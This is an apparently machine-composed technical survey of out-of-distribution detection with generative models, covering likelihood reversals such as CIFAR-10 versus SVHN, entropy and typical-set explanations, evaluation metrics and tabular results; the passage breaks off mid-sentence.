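# Out-of-distribution detection and generative fit in energy-based and likelihood-based models: do the two objectives conflict?

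## Densities, energies and the two uses of a generative model

A generative model is a statistical model that learns from examples, such as photographs, to represent the probability distribution they came from. Engineers use these models to draw new samples from the distribution, as image generators do, and to test whether a new input fits it, which helps keep another system from acting on inputs it cannot handle. The second use is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and OOD otherwise.

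*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of shift. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a new class, as when a user uploads a selfie to a food classifier. In a covariate shift, the classes stay the same but their appearance changes, for instance from photographs to sketches. Most detection research is about semantic shift. A generative model trained without labels learns only from the raw inputs, so either kind of shift can change its output.

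In practice, a generative model is often good at generating samples but poor at detecting out-of-distribution inputs, or the reverse, and there is more than one explanation for this. In theory, a model that has captured the data distribution should do both well, since its samples would look like the data and it would assign low probability to foreign inputs.

### How each kind of model gives a likelihood

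A density model assigns every possible input x a non-negative number p(x), called the likelihood of x, and p integrates to one over all inputs. The likelihood can exceed one because it is a density rather than a probability. For example, a variable distributed uniformly between 0 and 0.1 has density 10 everywhere in that interval. Integrating p over a region gives the probability that x falls in that region.

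The standard training method, maximum likelihood, adjusts the model to maximise the average of log p(x) over the training examples. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) explains that this amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over the data of log p₀(x) − log p(x), where p₀ is the true density of the data. The model does not affect the log p₀ term, and the divergence is zero only when p equals p₀.

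Model families differ in how much of p(x) they can compute.

Autoregressive models such as PixelCNN put the pixel values in a fixed order and multiply the probability of each value given all earlier ones. The product is an exact likelihood.

Normalizing flows such as Glow use an invertible network f to map x to a point z = f(x) with a simple density, usually Gaussian. The likelihood is again exact. It is given by log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂f/∂x|, where p(z) is the density of z and the last term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes volume around x.

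Variational autoencoders generate an input from a short hidden code plus noise. The exact likelihood is an integral over all codes that is intractable to compute, so these models give a lower bound on log p(x). Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, point out that this bound can be far below the true value.

Diffusion models add noise to data in many steps and learn to reverse the process, which amounts to learning the gradient of the log density at each noise level. Their likelihood can be bounded, or computed through a differential equation that turns the model into a continuous flow. The bound is a sum over noise levels, and *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) found that estimating it from 20 random terms was enough for OOD detection.

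Energy-based models give the likelihood up to an unknown constant factor. Generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce samples that a second network cannot distinguish from real data, have no tractable likelihood.

### Energy and the partition function

An energy function is a network with a single number E(x) as its output. It defines a density by

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, where Z = ∫ exp(−E(x)) dx.

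Low energy means high density. Z is the partition function, the constant that makes the density integrate to one. Song and Kingma (2021) stress in *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models* that almost any regression network can serve as the energy function E, provided that Z is finite. But Z is hard to compute because it is an integral over the whole input space. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values, so a grid with only two settings for each value would have more than 10⁹²⁴ points.

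For ranking inputs within one model, the missing constant does no harm. Take two inputs a and b:

log p(a) − log p(b) = (−E(a) − log Z) − (−E(b) − log Z) = E(b) − E(a).

If E(a) = 2 and E(b) = 5, the density at a is e³ (about 20) times the density at b, whatever the value of Z. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) makes the same point by adding a constant to every energy, which multiplies the weights and Z by the same factor and leaves the density unchanged.

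Sampling does not require Z either. Z does not depend on x, so the gradient of log p(x) with respect to x is −∇E(x). Langevin sampling needs only this gradient, because it repeatedly takes small steps down the energy gradient and adds noise to each one.

Training is another matter, because Z changes with the network's parameters. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning*, a 2022 review, shows the danger with a Gaussian, whose energy is x²/2σ² and whose Z is √(2πσ²). Leave Z out, and the way to give the data low energy is to make σ infinite. The Z term pulls in the opposite direction, and the right σ is where the two balance. For a neural network, Song and Kingma derive the corresponding gradient of the log-likelihood:

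∇ log p(x) = −∇E(x) + (the average of ∇E over samples from the model),

with gradients now taken with respect to the parameters. Each training step therefore lowers the energy of real data and raises the energy of negative samples, points that usually come from the current model.

Z also matters when researchers compare two models, or two checkpoints (saved versions) of one model, because a lower average energy on test data may reflect only a different Z. *Learning Through Energy Refinement and Manifold Projection* (Zemouri, 2026) notes that energy-based models offer no obvious likelihood for choosing among checkpoints, and tries several substitutes.

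### Detection by threshold

Flagging inputs by their low density is older than deep learning. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, treated novel inputs as an important source of error in neural networks and demonstrated a quantitative test for novelty on a system that monitored oil flow in pipelines. A network's predictions deserve little trust where training data were sparse, because it had few examples to learn from there. So one fits a density model p(x) to the training inputs and refuses to predict wherever p(x) falls below a threshold.

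A threshold on log p(x) is equivalent to a threshold on energy: log p(x) < t exactly when E(x) > −t − log Z. The right-hand side is constant, so an engineer can set the threshold directly on the energy scale. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) choose the threshold from in-distribution data alone, so that the detector accepts a high fraction of familiar inputs. The detection score is the number that the detector compares with the threshold. Here a higher score means a more suspicious input, so energy can be the score unchanged, whereas Liu and colleagues use negative energy.

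Researchers usually test detectors on pairs of public image sets, training on one and treating the other as out-of-distribution. The most common training set is CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes (such as dogs, horses and trucks). It is usually paired with SVHN (house numbers from street photographs), CIFAR-100 (photographs in a hundred other classes) or CelebA (faces of celebrities). For greyscale images, the standard pair is Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) against MNIST (handwritten digits). Some pairs are harder than others. SVHN differs from CIFAR-10 in both content and appearance, while CIFAR-100 has the same format and a similar look, so it differs in little besides its classes. Nalisnick and colleagues found that several kinds of model trained on CIFAR-10 gave SVHN images a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images, a likelihood reversal, even though one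 would expect SVHN to be easy to detect.

### Measures of detection

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the most common measure of OOD detection. The curve plots the detector's true positive rate against its false positive rate as the threshold varies. The area equals the probability that the detector scores a random OOD input as more likely to be OOD than a random in-distribution input. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower value means the detector ranks such pairs in the wrong order more often than not.

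Suppose four in-distribution images have energies 1, 2, 3 and 6, and four OOD images have energies 4, 5, 7 and 8. The OOD image has the higher energy in 14 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 14/16 = 0.875. The two exceptions pair the in-distribution image at 6 with the OOD images at 4 and 5. Adding 1,000 to all eight energies would not change their order, so AUROC can be computed without the normalizing constant Z.

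FPR95 is the fraction of OOD inputs that a detector accepts by mistake when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. With only four familiar images, the detector must accept all four to reach 95%. One of them scores 6, so the threshold has to rise to 6, and the detector also accepts the foreign images at 4 and 5. FPR95 is therefore 50%, entirely because of that one familiar image.

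AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. Yang and colleagues warn that it comes in two versions, depending on which group counts as positive. In the example, AUPR, computed as average precision, is 0.89 with the OOD images as positives and 0.92 with the familiar ones. Unlike AUROC, it also depends on how many inputs of each kind the test set has.

The choice of measure can decide which detector looks better. Liu and colleagues computed two detection scores from the same CIFAR-10 classifier, one from its confidence and one from an energy, and tested both on SVHN. The energy score had a better FPR95 than the confidence score (35.6% against 48.5%) but a slightly worse AUROC (91.0% against 91.9%).

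### Measures of generative fit

Generative fit is how closely a model matches the training distribution. It is measured in two ways, by likelihood on held-out data and by sample quality, which capture different aspects of fit.

Papers on images usually report held-out likelihood in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so lower is better. Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and a continuous density could achieve an arbitrarily high likelihood by putting narrow spikes on them. Researchers usually prevent this by adding uniform noise to the pixels. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, show that the resulting figure is an upper limit on the average number of bits that an ideal lossless compressor built from the model would need. The small version of Glow that Nalisnick and colleagues trained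 on CIFAR-10 reached 3.46 bits per dimension on test images, or about 10,600 bits per image, compared with 24,576 for the raw pixels. The full-sized Glow reached 3.35, or about 340 fewer bits per image.

The usual measure of sample quality is FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance. It passes real and generated images through a network called Inception, fits a Gaussian to the features of each set, and computes

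FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

from the two means μ and covariances Σ. Lower is better. The value depends on the feature network, so figures from different networks do not compare: Zemouri used a classifier trained on MNIST, and his best FID is 2,834. Lee, Gladstone and Du (2026), in *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis*, report 3.82 for an energy-based model of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at 256×256 pixels.

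A generative model can produce excellent samples and have a very poor likelihood, or the reverse. Theis and colleagues give an example of each. A lookup table that stores training images and adds imperceptible noise produces excellent samples, but has a very poor likelihood on new images. The second example mixes a good density p with a bad one q, as 0.01p(x) + 0.99q(x). Although 99% of the mixture's samples are bad, the log-likelihood of any image is at most log 100, or 4.61 nats (units of the natural logarithm), below its value under p. On CIFAR-10 that is about 0.002 bits per dimension, while models can differ by thousands of nats.

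Suppose q in the same mixture is uniform noise, with the same density c for every image. The mixture's density is then 0.01p(x) + 0.99c, which increases with p(x), so the mixture ranks all inputs exactly as p does. Its AUROC is identical to p's, even though 99% of its samples are noise. Bad samples therefore don't prove that a model is bad at detection. This example shows that the two abilities can be independent, but they would conflict only if improving one made the other worse.

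Lee and colleagues measured both generation and out-of-distribution detection in one network. Its FID of 3.82 is better than that of similarly sized diffusion transformers run without guidance (an extra sampling aid). With the network's energy as the detection score, the mean AUROC over four out-of-distribution image sets was 0.717. The AUROC was 0.904 on iNaturalist, a set of wildlife photographs, but only 0.636 on the scenes of Places365. This gap could have several explanations.

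### Three claims about the conflict

The statement that detection and generative fit conflict can mean any of three things, and each calls for different evidence.

1. The optimal functions differ. Perfect generative fit means p = p₀. The best possible detector, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma that Duarte and colleagues cite for classifiers, ranks inputs by the ratio p₁(x)/p₀(x), where p₁ is the density of the OOD inputs. When p₁ is constant, both functions give the same ranking. When it is not, the rankings can differ, and no improvement in training would make p₀ alone the best detection score.

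2. The usual training methods force a choice. Here a single function could do both jobs well enough, but the known ways of training it for one job spoil it for the other. Negative samples are the obvious suspect, since they decide where the energy goes up. A training method that achieved both would refute the claim.

3. Only tuning and checkpoint selection force a choice. On this view, one training run can pass through good generators and good detectors at different moments, and researchers keep whichever version suits their purpose. Zemouri trained a model on MNIST thirteen times and found that the best checkpoints for detection did not systematically coincide with the best for generation. When he selected for the widest energy gap between training images and the model's own samples, FID ranged from 8,790 to 20,593; when he selected for FID itself, it ranged from 2,834 to 4,589. Selecting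 for detection has a further difficulty, because it normally requires examples of the OOD inputs to come. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) tested simulated stand-ins such as noise images, and performance varied significantly with the level of noise.

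## How likelihood fails as a detection score

### The original experiments

The small Glow that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images but only 2.389 on SVHN, so SVHN images had a higher log-likelihood by about 3,300 bits per image on average. A second Glow, trained on Fashion-MNIST, averaged 2.958 on Fashion-MNIST test images and 1.833 on MNIST.

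A few outlier images cannot explain this reversal, because histograms of the log-likelihoods show SVHN as a whole shifted toward higher values. Overfitting cannot explain it either, because even Glow's training images averaged 3.386 bits, almost a full bit worse than SVHN. The reversal also occurred when Glow was trained on CelebA and tested on SVHN, and when it was trained on ImageNet, where the gap was large for SVHN and modest for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder showed the reversal on both of the original pairs too, although they compute likelihood quite differently from a flow.

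Swapping the two data sets makes the problem disappear. Glow trained on SVHN correctly gives CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood than SVHN images, and Glow trained on MNIST does the same with Fashion-MNIST. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) observes that the more complicated data set of a pair gets the lower likelihoods. Training on a data set still raises its likelihood. SVHN images take 2.057 bits per dimension under the SVHN model and 2.389 under the CIFAR-10 model, a difference of about 1,000 bits per image. But CIFAR-10 images need so many more bits than SVHN images that SVHN images still get the higher likelihood under the CIFAR-10 model.

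Constant images are the extreme case. A grey image with every pixel at 128 took 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model, far fewer than any set of photographs, and a black image took 0.339 under the Fashion-MNIST model. Images of random pixels took 15.773 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model and 8.686 under the Fashion-MNIST model. A detector that thresholds likelihood would therefore reject random pixels but accept a constant image.

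Nalisnick and colleagues then looked for a technical cause. When they split Glow's log-likelihood into its two terms, the density of z was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, but the volume term was much higher. So they built a constant-volume Glow, in which the layers that normally rescale values can only shift them and the volume term is the same for every input. This model still assigned higher likelihood to SVHN. Averaging the likelihoods of five independently trained models changed almost nothing. Stopping the training early would not have helped with this pair of datasets either, since their likelihood curves never crossed.

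### Why low-variance data come out ahead

The constant-volume model is simple enough to analyse. With p₀, p₁ and p again the densities of the training data, the OOD inputs and the model, a reversal on average means that this gap is positive:

gap = E₁[log p(x)] − E₀[log p(x)],

where E₁ and E₀ are averages over OOD inputs and training data. Nalisnick and colleagues replace log p by its second-order expansion around a point m:

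log p(x) ≈ log p(m) + gᵀ(x − m) + ½(x − m)ᵀH(x − m).

Here g is the gradient of log p at m, and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how log p curves. Averaging over each distribution and subtracting cancels log p(m) and leaves

gap ≈ gᵀ(μ₁ − μ₀) + ½ Tr[H(Σ₁ − Σ₀)],

with μ for the means and Σ for the covariance matrices around m. The gap thus has one part that depends on where the two data sets are centred and another that depends on how widely they spread.

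If both data sets have the same mean, and m is that mean, the part with the means vanishes. This is roughly true of CIFAR-10 and SVHN: the average value of a pixel never differs between them by as much as 38 levels out of 256. That leaves the spread. In a constant-volume flow the volume term has no curvature, and the Gaussian density of z curves downwards. If one also treats the pixels as uncorrelated, the gap becomes

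gap ≈ (1/2σ²) Σ_c α_c² (V₀,c − V₁,c),

where c runs over the three colour channels, V is the pixel variance summed over the image, σ² is the variance of the Gaussian, and α_c is a product of sums of network weights. Because α_c enters squared, no setting of the weights can change the sign of its term. With pixels scaled to run from 0 to 1, the summed variances are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10 and 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN. All three differences are positive, so the formula predicts that every constant-volume Glow will favour SVHN on average. The differences in spread are not dramatic. In the first channel a typical pixel strays from its mean by about 63 levels in CIFAR-10 and 56 in SVHN.

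Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. In a simplified version of this case, the data follow a standard Gaussian in every dimension, the model matches them perfectly, and the outliers have the same mean but half the standard deviation. Apart from a constant, log p(x) is −x²/2 per dimension, which averages −0.5 for the data and −0.125 for the outliers. The outliers therefore score 0.375 nats higher per dimension on average, or 1,152 nats higher in 3,072 dimensions, because their values lie closer to the mean, where the density is highest.

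The formula also accounts for the asymmetry, since swapping the data sets flips its sign. It fits the ImageNet results too, where likelihood rises as variance falls, from ImageNet (the highest variance) to SVHN (the lowest). Nalisnick and colleagues tested the idea directly by "graying" images, which means moving every pixel towards 128. This reduced the variance and raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images.

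They call the expansion a crude approximation, and its weakest step is probably treating pixels as uncorrelated, since neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually almost equal. An experiment in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) suggests how much this matters. Kim and Yoon trained ordinary Glow models on CIFAR-10 and CelebA and added faint Gaussian noise to the SVHN images only. The AUROC rose steadily with the noise and was close to 1 once the noise's standard deviation passed about 0.01. If pixels run from 0 to 1, noise of that size adds only 0.1 to the summed variance of each SVHN channel, which falls short of CIFAR-10's by 6.5 to 14.5, yet the ranking reversed completely. This is probably because log p curves far more steeply in some directions than in others, and noise makes neighbouring pixels differ, which is the kind of small change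 that lowers log p most. The general formula with H and Σ can account for this effect, but the version with one variance per channel leaves it out.

### Newer models, same pairs

Diffusion models generate much better images than Glow, but their likelihoods have the same fault. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 pixels and computed its likelihoods with the differential-equation method. SVHN images still ranked above CIFAR-10 images in likelihood, even though the model was trained on CIFAR-10.

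The fullest recent measurements are for flow matching, which trains a network to predict the velocity that carries a noise sample to a data sample along a straight line. Following the learned velocities backwards turns an image into noise and gives the image's likelihood. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) trained flow-matching models on three image sets and tested each set against the other two. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) ran Glow on the same pairs of image sets in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*. The table gives the AUROC of plain likelihood in both studies.

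| Training set | OOD set | Glow (Kim and colleagues) | Flow matching (Bomatter and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.072 | 0.105 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.154 | 0.179 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.985 | 0.999 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.748 | 0.728 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.509 | 0.496 |

The two columns never differ by more than about 0.03, so the outcome depends far more on the data sets than on the model family. Reversal is only one possible outcome. Likelihood detects CIFAR-10 images and faces almost perfectly after training on SVHN, but it is at chance on faces after training on CIFAR-10. Detection between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is close to chance in both directions, with Glow AUROCs of 0.526 and 0.486.

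Bomatter and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 model on CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 test images with 19 kinds of artificial damage that change their appearance but not their content. The AUROC averaged 0.59 across all 19 kinds but varied widely between them. Likelihood detected every kind of added noise, with AUROCs of 1.00 for Gaussian, shot, speckle and impulse noise. It failed on damage that removes detail, where the damaged images tended to get higher likelihoods than the clean ones. The AUROC was 0.19 for reduced contrast, 0.20 for Gaussian blur and 0.33 for fog. Simple images also got the highest likelihoods in the comparison with SVHN. These images had constant backgrounds, and some of them came from CIFAR-10.

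High-resolution diffusion models show an effect similar to Nalisnick's grey squares. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) describes a procedure that steers a diffusion model towards images of unusually high density. It produced blurry pictures and cartoons, although the training data contained no cartoons, and these had higher densities than regular samples. Images with smaller compressed files also tended to have higher density. *Devil is in the Details* (2025) finds that, among ordinary samples too, smoother images have higher density than richly detailed ones.

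None of this harms generation, because the usual sampling methods do not search for the densest images and users almost never see them. But a detector must score any input, including the blurred and blank images that sampling rarely produces, so a density function that works well for generation can work badly for detection.

### Brain recordings and network traffic

This problem also occurs with data other than photographs. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) trained a flow-matching model on two-second segments of EEG, the electrical activity of the brain recorded from the scalp. The recordings came from a hospital collection with more than 2,300 participants. The OOD inputs were test segments altered in ways that could happen by accident in a clinic, such as through a wrong filter setting.

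Likelihood worked well for detecting EEG segments with a changed reference electrode (AUROC 0.93 to 0.95) or with all channels shuffled (0.82). It failed on segments passed through a low-pass filter, which removes fast oscillations and leaves a smoother signal. The AUROC fell to 0.246 with a 30 Hz cutoff and to 0.016 with a 15 Hz cutoff, which means that at 15 Hz the filtered segments almost always had higher likelihoods than the unfiltered ones. Completely flat segments, the EEG equivalent of a plain grey image, had the highest likelihoods.

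Overall variance again poorly predicts how severe the reversal is. Most of the power in an EEG lies at low frequencies, so a high-pass filter at 8 Hz removes far more variance than a low-pass filter at 15 Hz. Yet the high-pass filter caused a much milder reversal, with an AUROC of 0.367. As with the noisy SVHN images, fine irregular detail seems to matter more than overall variance.

Bomatter and Gouk also varied the amount of training data, starting from 125 segments, with signals smoothed by resampling as the OOD inputs. Detection by likelihood got worse as the training set grew, while most of the other detectors improved. More data normally improves generative fit, so this is some evidence that better fit can make the reversal worse, though it comes from only one kind of alteration.

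In other data, out-of-distribution inputs do have low likelihood. *FlowGuard* (2026) uses flow matching to protect intrusion detectors in energy systems from attackers who send artificial queries to copy them. The system sets an accepted range of likelihoods from legitimate traffic and flags queries that fall below it. The paper warns that one must first establish, for each data set and model, whether high or low likelihood is suspicious. This requirement is awkward for a detector of unknown inputs, because one cannot tell from legitimate data alone whether the next outlier will have a higher or lower likelihood than that data.

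### Why tables of data rarely show a reversal

The largest test outside images is the tabular study by Kim and colleagues. For each of the 47 tabular data sets in ADBench, a public benchmark for anomaly detection, they trained a flow on half of the normal rows and tested it on the remaining normal rows and all the anomalies. The flow was NICE, an early design that only shifts values, much like the constant-volume Glow. They compared its likelihood with 13 other detectors. For each method, they used the single configuration with the best average AUROC over the same data sets, which slightly inflates every method's results.

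Likelihood had the highest mean AUROC, at 0.858, against 0.836 for the next-best method. It scored below 0.5 on only one data set, yeast (0.465), and between 0.5 and 0.6 on four others.

An AUROC below 0.5 can also mean that a data set is simply hard, so Kim and colleagues propose a stricter definition of the failure: a large share of the other detectors must beat the likelihood, and even the smallest winning margin must be substantial. Yeast does not meet this definition. Seven of the 13 detectors beat the flow there, but one did so by only 0.0002, and eight of the 13 also scored below 0.5. The margin condition is lenient, since one detector that barely beats the flow is enough to rule out a failure. But the conclusion does not depend on that condition, because the widest margin by which any detector beat the flow on any of the 47 data sets was 0.166, whereas Glow trails ordinary detectors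 by more than 0.8 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

One of the two reasons Kim and colleagues give for the difference is dimension. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 features, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. When features are independent, the log-likelihood is a sum over them, so a small advantage for the outliers in each feature adds up, as in the Gaussian toy case. Kim and colleagues prove that if the outliers have sufficiently lower entropy than the normal data, a lower bound on the average likelihood gap falls linearly with the number of dimensions.

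They tested this on images by keeping from 1,024 down to 30 independent components and training another flow, RealNVP, on those. With CelebA as the training set and SVHN as the OOD set, the AUROC rose from 0.121 to 0.471 as the number of components fell. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it rose only from 0.231 to 0.314. Using fewer components made detection worse in the opposite direction, where it works, and the AUROC for SVHN against CIFAR-100 fell from 0.993 to 0.862. High dimension thus appears to amplify whichever ordering a pair of datasets already has. It does not create the reversal by itself, and reducing the dimension did not fully remove the reversal here.

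The other reason is correlation between features. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, whereas the columns of a table may hold an age, a price and a category. Kim and colleagues measure this through intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent directions the data vary in. For CIFAR-10 the estimate is 11, or 0.4% of the 3,072 pixel values, and none of their four image sets exceeds 2%. For four of the tables they list, the ratio of intrinsic dimension to number of features ranges from 39% to 81%. Of the 28 tables on which the flow placed third or lower, 82% had a ratio below 50%. This is weaker evidence than it seems unless the ratio is clearly higher on the tables where the flow did well.

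ADBench includes ten sets of image and text embeddings, which are lists of features computed by a trained network, and the flow beat all the deep-learning competitors on nine of them. Yet the intrinsic dimension of the CIFAR-10 embeddings is about 23 out of 512, or 4.5%, which is much closer to that of raw images than to that of most tables. Low correlation can therefore hardly be the whole explanation for the flow's success, and what the features represent probably matters too.

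Ding and colleagues' results support this. When they trained their diffusion model on features from a CIFAR-10 classifier instead of on pixels, CIFAR-10 ranked above SVHN. They then used ImageNet as the familiar data and tried several encoders trained without labels. With DINOv2, the mean AUROC over four OOD sets was 0.932. With MAE, an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of an image, the mean was 0.638, and the AUROC on iNaturalist was only 0.414. A nearest-neighbour detector reached only 0.480 on the same MAE features, so the poor detection is mostly due to the encoder. Using features also makes the diffusion model less useful for generation, because it now produces lists of features that can't be turned back into images without a decoder.

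## Why even an exact density can rank outliers wrongly

Every failure in the last section came from a trained model. No trained model matches its data exactly, so better training might prevent these failures. We can test whether it always would by assuming a perfect fit, where the model's density p equals the true density p₀, and asking how p₀ ranks the outliers.

### Entropy can outweigh difference

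For outliers with density p₁, write log p(x) as log p₁(x) − log[p₁(x)/p(x)] and average over the outliers. This gives

E₁[log p] = −H(p₁) − KL(p₁‖p).

H(p₁) is the entropy of the outliers, the average of −log p₁(x). It is high when they cover many different inputs and low when they are nearly all alike. KL(p₁‖p) is their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model, which grows as the two distributions become more different. A detector needs only the divergence, but Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that the entropy can outweigh it. Under a perfect model the training data have zero divergence and an average log-likelihood of −H(p₀), so the outliers come out ahead on average whenever

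H(p₀) − H(p₁) > KL(p₁‖p₀).

The Gaussian example from the last section, in which the outliers have half the standard deviation of the data, meets this condition. Per dimension, the entropy is 1.419 nats for the data and 0.726 for the outliers, and the divergence is 0.318. The average log-likelihood per dimension is therefore −1.419 for the data and −0.726 − 0.318 = −1.044 for the outliers. The difference of 0.375 nats per dimension gives the gap of 1,152 nats over all 3,072 dimensions.

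Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to show that when outliers have a much higher average log-likelihood than the data, few individual outliers score below the data. If μ is the gap between the averages and σ² is the sum of the two variances of the log-likelihood, a random outlier has a higher likelihood than a random data point with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². In the example, the variances are 1,536 and 96, so the bound is 99.8%. The true probability is far closer to 100% because the gap is about 28 standard deviations, so the AUROC of a perfect density is practically zero.

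The ratio of the two densities separates the same inputs almost perfectly. Its logarithm, log p₀(x) − log p₁(x), is 1.5x² − 0.693 per dimension. Summed over all dimensions, it averages 2,479 for the data and −977 for the outliers, with standard deviations of 118 and 29. Both the ratio and the plain density depend only on the sum of squares, but the ratio increases with that sum while the density decreases. Reversing the likelihood ranking would not work in general, because outliers with a standard deviation of 2 have lower likelihoods than the data and would then be ranked wrongly.

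For images, the original Glow figures allow a rough estimate of both terms. The bits per dimension that each data set takes under its own model approximate its entropy, and the two entropies differ by about 1.41 bits. SVHN images take about 0.33 more bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model than under their own, so the divergence is roughly a quarter of the entropy difference. Each Glow model fits its data imperfectly, which inflates its figure, and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem left measuring the terms to future work because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions. The decomposition is also consistent with an experiment by Kim and Yoon, who undid the reversal by adding faint noise to SVHN images, since noise raises their entropy.

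### The typical set

The same Gaussian has its highest density at the origin, where samples almost never occur. The log density there is 1,536 nats above the average for a sample. Samples lie about √3,072 ≈ 55.4 from the origin, give or take 0.7, because the squared distance is a sum of 3,072 independent terms that each average 1. The chance that a sample falls within half that distance is below 10⁻⁴²⁴. Density is higher near the origin, but that region has very little volume, because halving the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions divides its volume by about 10⁹²⁵.

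The thin shell at radius 55.4 is the typical set of this Gaussian, the set of points where −log p(x) is close to the entropy. In information theory, the typical set is defined for sequences of N independent draws and provably holds nearly all the probability when N is large. The idea applies to a single image only by analogy. If all pixel values were independent, log p(x) would be a sum of 3,072 terms, and the dimension could serve as N. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) caution in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* that they know of such concentration results only for special families of distributions, which do not cover natural images. Some detectors still apply the definition to single inputs, including *SCOPED* (2025), which uses it with diffusion models.

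If samples come from the typical set, a detector should flag inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this into a test for batches of M inputs. The detection score is

| (1/M) Σ −log p(x_m) − Ĥ |,

where Ĥ is the average of −log p(x) over the training set. To set the threshold, they draw many batches of size M from held-out data and take the 99th percentile of their detection scores. The table gives the percentage of batches that the test flagged. NotMNIST is a set of letters in many typefaces.

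| Model and training set | OOD set | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 14 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 20 | 74 |
| Variational autoencoder, Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST | 1 | 1 | 1 |

False alarms stayed at 5% or below. Batches of ten are enough to fix both classic reversals, but an application that receives one input at a time cannot use them. The last two rows show that the outcome depends on the model. PixelCNN's likelihoods for clothes and letters overlap almost completely, so no batch size helps. Larger batches also did not help a Glow trained on CelebA and tested on CIFAR-10, because the OOD set's average was closer to Ĥ than the CelebA test set's. Against CIFAR-100, the CIFAR-10 Glow flagged only about 20% of batches, even with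 150 images per batch.

Wang and colleagues measured a version of the typicality test for single inputs, which flags an image if its likelihood is far from the median of the training distribution in either direction. With the autoregressive model PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for SVHN rose from 0.16 to 0.69, while for CelebA it fell from 0.88 to 0.77. It fell because a two-sided test does worse than a one-sided test when the outliers all lie on the low side. Kim and colleagues also found that the typicality test did worse than plain likelihood on every aggregate measure for tabular data, where reversal is rare. It did improve the result on yeast, the one data set where likelihood had scored below 0.5.

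Wang and colleagues also fitted a multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10 pixels. Its likelihood gave an AUROC of 0.02 for SVHN, and the two-sided version gave 0.76. A reversal therefore does not require a deep network.

The typicality test can miss outliers even when the density is exact. *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (2025) notes that the test monitors only the average log-likelihood, so it has power only against changes that move this average. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use their decomposition to explain that the test accounts for the entropy of the training data but ignores the entropy of the incoming data, so a lower entropy and a higher divergence can cancel. In the Gaussian example, take outliers with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a mean of 0.866 in every dimension. Their squares average 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, exactly as for the data, so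 the average log-likelihood per dimension is −1.419 for both. The log-likelihoods of individual outliers lie closer to that average than those of the data do, so the typicality test ranks the outliers as slightly more normal than real samples, with an AUROC of about 0.37. Averaging the 3,072 values in each sample would expose the outliers, because the result is 0.866 for them and within a few hundredths of zero for the data.

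### Density depends on the coordinates

Charline Le Lan and Laurent Dinh object to density itself as a measure of normality. As Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, see it, an input is only one representation of the thing it describes. A photograph can be stored as pixel values or in any other invertible encoding, and whether the photograph is an outlier should not depend on the encoding. They make this a principle: with unlimited data and a perfect model, an invertible change of coordinates must leave the verdicts of a detector unchanged. Density violates the principle. If z = f(x), then

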